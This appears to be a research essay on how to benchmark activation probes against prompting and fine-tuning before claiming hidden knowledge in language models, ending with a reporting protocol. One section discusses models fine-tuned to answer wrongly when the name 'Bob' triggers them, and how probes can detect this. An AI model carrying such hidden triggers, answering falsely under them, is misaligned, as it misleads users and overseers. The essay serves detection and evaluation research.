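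| Candidate answers | Have the model choose from the same answers, or score them by its output probabilities |
| The best of many layers or attention heads | Choose the best of a similar number of prompts and answer formats |
| A fitted threshold | Fit a threshold to the model's margins on the same labels |
| Activations from after the answer | Show the model the answer, then ask whether it is correct |

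Most published comparisons match only some of these rows. For example, Park and colleagues gave the probe and the model identical options but gave labelled examples only to the probe.

Two methods can also learn very different amounts from the same labels. If an experimenter uses 5,000 labels to choose between four prompts, the choice passes at most two bits to the model, because two yes/no answers can identify one of four prompts. The labels hold up to 5,000 bits, and a probe with several thousand weights can learn a large part of that. Few-shot examples and fitted combinations of prompts pass on more than a choice between prompts does, and fine-tuning can pass on the most.

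### Three baselines for three claims

The **ordinary prompt** is a natural question with no labelled examples, run with the decoding settings users get, which for current chatbots often include thinking. This baseline shows what a user sees, so it suits a developer who wants to know whether a probe could catch wrong answers in a product.

The **best-elicited frozen model** is the same model the probe reads, with its weights unchanged. The experimenter uses the probe's training labels to choose the prompt, worked examples, answer format, threshold, decoding rule and amount of reasoning, then runs the best combination once on the test questions. A claim that a model's outputs can't reveal what its activations contain should be tested against this baseline. If this baseline matches the probe, the right prompt could have drawn out the knowledge.

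A **fine-tuned model** learns from the probe's labels by changing its own weights. Its score shows how much a more flexible learner than a linear probe can gain from those labels. Because the weights have changed, the score can't show what the original model was able to say. If the fine-tuned model beats the probe, much of the probe's high score may come from its labels.

Suppose a probe scores 80%, the ordinary prompt 55%, the best-elicited model 74% and the fine-tuned model 83%. These results support three different conclusions. With the ordinary prompt, users get answers that score 25 points below the probe, the best-elicited answers leave out at most six points of what the probe found, and fine-tuning uses the labels better than the probe does. A paper that reports only the 25-point gap leaves readers to assume that it also measures hidden knowledge.

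### Fine-tuning on the probe's labels

Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT2-XL beat a probe on the original model on SciQ and CREAK but narrowly lost to it on BoolQ. The probe's accuracies imply that the fine-tuned model scored about 61% on BoolQ, 86% on SciQ and 68% on CREAK, compared with 62%, 76% and 51% before fine-tuning. Training on labels therefore raised accuracy by about 10 points on SciQ and 16 on CREAK, but did not improve it on BoolQ, where the model still did no better than always answering "yes".

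The probe was trained on both correct and incorrect answers, while the fine-tuned model saw only true pairs. Liu and colleagues also left out a fourth combination, a probe on the fine-tuned model. If such a probe still beat the fine-tuned model's answers, the labels could not explain the gap.

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, found the opposite on a different kind of task. The models compared two texts for qualities such as coherence, or chose the more sensible of two statements about a story. The researchers wrote two prompts for each comparison, one ending in "Choice 1" and the other in "Choice 2", and trained a probe on the difference between the two final activations.

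Maiya and colleagues gave the probes 5,000 labelled examples and fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on the same number. One version of the fine-tuning updated every weight, and the other used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The probes beat both versions at every size, by a wide margin on text quality and a smaller one on common sense. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning would need many more labels to learn the raters' preferences on text quality because those ratings are subjective. They expect fine-tuning to win once there are enough labels.

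Their fine-tuned models may also have been undertrained. The appendix describes a single pass through the data and no search for better training settings, which can greatly affect performance. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. For a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, they tried averaging 4 batches of data before each weight update instead of 128. This raised the AUROC on one development dataset from below 0.7 to about 0.9. If they had tried only 128, they would have reported a large lead for the probe. Results for their larger fine-tuned models also varied a lot between random seeds.

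Fine-tuning a model does not necessarily get the best performance from the labels. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on a small part of TruthfulQA, it gave fewer true and informative answers than the original model did with a few-shot prompt. The fairest baseline is the better of the fine-tuned and few-shot scores, with both methods tuned on the same development data.

### When the probe has no labels

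Labels can't fully explain why probes beat prompts. Maiya and colleagues also built unsupervised probes, which use the direction along which the activation differences vary most. These probes need labels only to tell which end of that direction means "better", yet they beat zero-shot prompting in every case except the smallest model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. The prompts were not badly biased either, because the researchers asked each question in both option orders and averaged the probabilities.

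But the baseline in that experiment was still an ordinary prompt. The researchers used a fixed template for each task, gave the models no worked examples, and had them give verdicts without reasoning first. The result rules out labels as the only cause of the probe's lead, but elicitation could still be a cause.

Another possible cause is where the probe reads the activations. The probes of Maiya and colleagues read them at the token that names a choice, one step after the model would have had to make that choice. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from the final token's activations in every layer, the F1 score of the models' own judgements changed by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers suggest that a model may use different features to assess an answer already in the text than to produce one. If so, the matching behavioural test is to show the model the answer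 and ask whether it is right.

### Prompted baselines in a study of high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues put more work than most into their behavioural baselines, though their task does not involve factual recall. For the prompted baselines, they wrote four templates and, for each model, kept the one that performed best on separate development data. They trained their probes on layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B, using about 8,000 conversations that GPT-4o had written and labelled, and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical records and conversations with chatbots.

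The prompted 70B model beat the probe on its own activations. The probe's mean AUROC was 0.916, and the prompted model's was 0.929 in one appendix and 0.970 in another, so its lead was either 1.3 or 5.4 points. The same discrepancy affects Llama 3.1 8B, where the probe scored 0.887 and the prompted model scored either 0.877 or 0.916, so which of them did better depends on which figure is right.

They also tried chain-of-thought, with mixed results.

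| Model | Change from chain-of-thought | AUROC, direct verdict | AUROC, after chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.051 | 0.908 | 0.959 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.010 | 0.945 | 0.955 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.015 | 0.916 | 0.901 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.042 | 0.970 | 0.928 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.116 | 0.713 | 0.597 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.222 | 0.766 | 0.544 |

The two smallest models did worse partly because many of their replies contained no valid verdict (35% for Gemma and 77% for Llama). Reasoning clearly helped only the 12B model and lowered the score of the largest. Because chain-of-thought doesn't always give the stronger baseline, an experimenter has to decide on development data whether to use it for each model.

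In another experiment, the researchers continued training the probes on a few conversations from the outside datasets. As few as 32 examples helped, and with more the probes overtook the prompted 70B model. But the prompted model had used these datasets' labels only to choose between four templates. The researchers neither put the new examples in its prompt nor fine-tuned the smaller models on them, and they list the missing fine-tuning as a limitation. The probes' lead therefore reflects both the information in the activations and extra training that the other methods did not get.

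Training on labels from the test datasets may explain why two studies disagree. Tillman and Mossing found that probes beat prompts on GPT-4o when the probes had enough training data. McKenzie and colleagues point out that those probes were trained on data much closer to the test data, and that their own prompts were better optimised. If so, a probe's lead depends partly on having labels from the same source as the test, which is a reason to measure how well it does without them.

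### Teaching and eliciting

Worked examples and tuned prompts can give a model information it didn't have, so a strong baseline that closes the gap doesn't prove that the model could have expressed the knowledge by itself. Zhong and colleagues showed that this can happen on LAMA, where tuned prompts led even a network with random weights to get some facts right. Someone who believes that models have hidden knowledge could argue that the zero-shot prompt is the only clean test, because it gives the model no such information.

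But labels can teach a probe in the same way. Maiya and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 70B with each of six datasets and tested them on the other five. Averaged over the 30 combinations, the F1 score was about 0.73 for supervised probes and about 0.83 for unsupervised ones. Supervised probes trained on different datasets learned mostly unrelated directions, while unsupervised probes learned mostly similar ones. The researchers conclude that the labels led each supervised probe to favour features of its own dataset over general ones. If the zero-shot prompt is the clean test of a model, the matching probe would have to be trained without labels or on a different dataset.

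Labels can teach a model or a probe the facts being tested, such as that "Volvo Buses" makes a particular bus, which would spoil the test. They can also teach the task, such as how long an answer should be, how often "yes" is correct, or whether superstitions count as true. Teaching the task is a legitimate part of elicitation, provided that the probe and the model both receive it. Keeping the test facts out of the training data prevents labels from teaching them directly, but either method can still learn regularities, such as which company makes most of the products in a dataset.

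To measure how much a model learns from the labels, researchers can repeat the training on a model with no knowledge to elicit, such as the same network with random weights, or vary the number of labels. Four worked examples closed most of Qwen3-0.6B's gap on the logic questions, and four yes/no labels are far too few to teach a model to reason. When a baseline needs thousands of labels to match a probe, it is harder to say whether the model learned something new from them or they elicited what it already knew.

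### Leakage on the probe's side

The probe's measured accuracy can be too high, and the model's can be too low. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li and colleagues describe splitting the TruthfulQA question–answer pairs at random, with four fifths for training and the rest for validation. They don't mention keeping all the answers to a question in the same set.

If the split did not group answers by question, nearly every validation pair shared its question with pairs in the training data. With seven answers per question, each of the other six had an 80% chance of being in the training set. On average 4.8 of them were there, and the chance that none was is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. Many true answers to a question are also paraphrases of one another. A probe could learn that "nothing happens" is the right sort of answer to a question about cracking knuckles, then recognise a reworded version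 in the validation set. That answer would count as a success even if the probe had learned nothing general about truth.

The remedy is a question-disjoint split, which keeps all the answers to a question, and any near-duplicate questions, on the same side. Li and colleagues were more careful when they tested their intervention, splitting the benchmark into halves and testing each half with directions found on the other. Their main text gives no probe accuracy for a split by question, so the size of any leak is unknown.

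Choosing the best of 1,024 heads on the validation data probably added much less. The validation set had about 1,200 pairs, which gives an accuracy near 83% a standard error of about 1.1 points. The best of many similar heads could score two or three standard errors too high by chance. But Li and colleagues also trained one probe on all the heads together, which required no selection, and it scored 84.4%. The choice of head therefore explains little of the 83.3%, though the combined probe would have benefited from the same leak.

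### Random labels and text-only classifiers

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same throughout training and test. Nothing about the language predicts these labels, so a probe can only succeed by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with high accuracy and low selectivity may have learned most of the task itself instead of reading the information from the model's representations.

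A control for truth probes could give each question a random label and apply it to all of that question's answers. If the same questions appear in both the training and test sets, a probe that recognises them will score above 50%, which reveals the leak. If the sets share no questions, its expected score is 50%. The labels must be assigned per question or per group of similar answers. If each question-answer pair gets its own random label, even a probe that memorised the training pairs would score about 50% on held-out pairs, so the control would not detect a leak.

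A text-only classifier tests for a different problem, that the wording of an answer may reveal its label. McKenzie and colleagues trained one on word frequencies in the same synthetic data they used for their probes, and it did far worse than their best probe on the outside datasets. They had also removed training examples that relied too heavily on telltale words.

One probe still reacted to single words. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not when the word "emergency" was deleted. A probe that beats a text-only classifier uses information the classifier missed, but it may also use surface cues. A more powerful text classifier would catch more of those cues. It can't be a large pretrained language model, because that would also use factual knowledge, and the baseline would no longer measure wording alone.

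For factual questions, the most useful text-only test shows only the answer. A simple decision tree can do well on TruthfulQA this way, so any probe trained on that benchmark should have this control.

### Beating every possible output score

Gekhman and colleagues set the strictest standard in this literature. Under their definition, a probe demonstrates hidden knowledge only if it ranks answers better than every external score, meaning every score that uses only the model's output probabilities:

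average K of the probe > highest average K of any external score + Δ.

The margin Δ, set with a significance test, excludes differences that could easily be due to chance. The maximum was estimated using just three output scores.

No experiment can try every external score, so a claim of hidden knowledge can never be finally confirmed, and a single new score that matched the probe would refute it. A better prompt would narrow the measured gap between the probe and the external scores. The measured gap can also be too small, because Gekhman and colleagues tried only one kind of probe and a better one would widen it. One kind is still enough to show that hidden knowledge exists if their external scores are good enough.

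Taken literally, the definition may also be impossible for some probes to satisfy. The model's margin between any two tokens is a weighted sum of h, the activations after its last layer, so each pair of tokens gives one linear equation in h. A vocabulary normally has many more tokens than h has entries, so someone who knew the output weights and all the probabilities could solve for h exactly. Any linear probe on h is then also a function of the output probabilities. This applies to the final-layer probes of Liu and colleagues, and would apply to final-layer probes on any similar model.

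Such a calculation isn't an ordinary reading of the model's answers, so the definition needs a limit on what counts as an external score. A practical limit is to allow the score no more labels, prompts and fitted parameters than the probe used. If the probe beats every score found in a serious search within that limit, the result supports a claim of hidden knowledge until someone finds a better external score.

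### Models trained to be wrong when a name appears

How hard a tester should search also depends on what the tester could know. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made it possible to study this directly in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* by fine-tuning eight open models on twelve datasets each. The fine-tuned models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". On addition problems, for example, the models with "Bob" in the prompt mark a sum as correct when its first digit is one too high.

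The researchers trained linear probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on hard questions in Bob's. They expressed the results as the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

(AUROC of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the truth in Alice's truthful contexts, and the floor is that of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's untruthful contexts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling, and 75% when the test questions were harder than the training ones. On the harder questions, its AUROC was 0.79 and the ceiling was about 0.87, which implies a floor of roughly 0.55.

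A tester who knows about the trigger can replace "Bob" with "Alice" in the prompt. The model's answers should then be about as good as the ceiling, which Mallen and colleagues say is similar to the AUROC of the model's own outputs. The behavioural baseline would beat the probe by about eight points, so the probe would reveal no hidden knowledge. If the tester doesn't know about the trigger and has labels only for easy questions in Alice's contexts, every prompt would look good on those questions, and prompt selection would give no reason to change the name. In Bob's contexts the baseline would stay near 0.55, leaving the probe about 24 points ahead.

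Both comparisons use the same model and the same probe, and each is fair for the tester it describes. Letting a tester try the name "Alice" makes sense for testing the claim that the model's outputs can't reveal its knowledge, but not when the worry is that a model may give wrong answers in conditions nobody has thought to test. In that case the probe should have no labels from those conditions either, and Mallen and colleagues met this requirement by training it only on Alice's contexts.

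The probe's success in this test depended on the layer, since probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong answers instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose AUROC gain over chance (0.5) was at least 95% of the best layer's gain on the training data. This rule uses no labels from Bob's contexts, so a tester who didn't know about the trigger could apply it too. A detector trained only on Alice's easy questions could also warn that tester about the trigger, since it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94.

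These models are an easy case in some ways. The trigger is a visible word in the prompt, and a model that had learned to be wrong on its own might not encode a correct answer in such an accessible form. The probes recovered less of the gap when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, and still less when they varied the wording of the prompts. On the datasets about capital cities and authors, the models barely learned Bob's errors, so the floor and ceiling were close together and the results were noisy. The evidence is therefore weakest on the kind of question where probe–generation gaps matter most for factual recall.

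### A protocol for reporting a gap

1. **State the claim before choosing the baseline.** Use the ordinary prompt for claims about what users see, the best-elicited frozen model for claims about hidden knowledge, and the fine-tuned model for claims about what the labels add.
2. **Split the data by question.** Put all the answers to a question, and all near-duplicate questions, in the same one of three sets for training, development and testing. For factual recall, keep the tested facts out of the other two sets as well.
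3. **Score the probe and the model on the same items.** Use the same candidate answers, the same metric and the same answer key, and give the chance level. Report the accuracy per question and the ranking within each question, because the two can disagree.
4. **Give both methods the same labels.** Say how many there were and what each method did with them. Repeat the comparison with several numbers of labels, including a handful.
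5. **Tune both methods on the development set.** Choose the layer and position for the probe, and the prompt, examples, answer format, threshold, decoding rule and amount of reasoning for the model. Report how many options each method had.
6. **Report all the baselines side by side.** Give the average and range over ordinary prompts, the best-elicited score, and the fine-tuned score with the training settings tried. Subtract the strongest relevant baseline from the probe's score, and show the weaker ones too.
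7. **Run controls on the probe.** Train a text-only classifier with the question hidden, a probe on random labels that stay fixed for each question, and a probe on a network with random weights.
8. **Give an uncertainty range for the difference itself.** Suppose that, on 1,000 questions, the probe alone is right on 120 and the model alone on 80. The probe leads by 4 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 7 points. Repeat any fine-tuning with several random seeds.
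9. **Test both methods on data that neither was tuned on.** Use another dataset, or a context where the model behaves differently, and say what the tester knew about that context in advance.
10. **Publish the scores for every item.** Include the model's margins, its sampled answers and the probe's outputs, so that other researchers can try a better prompt or output score on the same questions.
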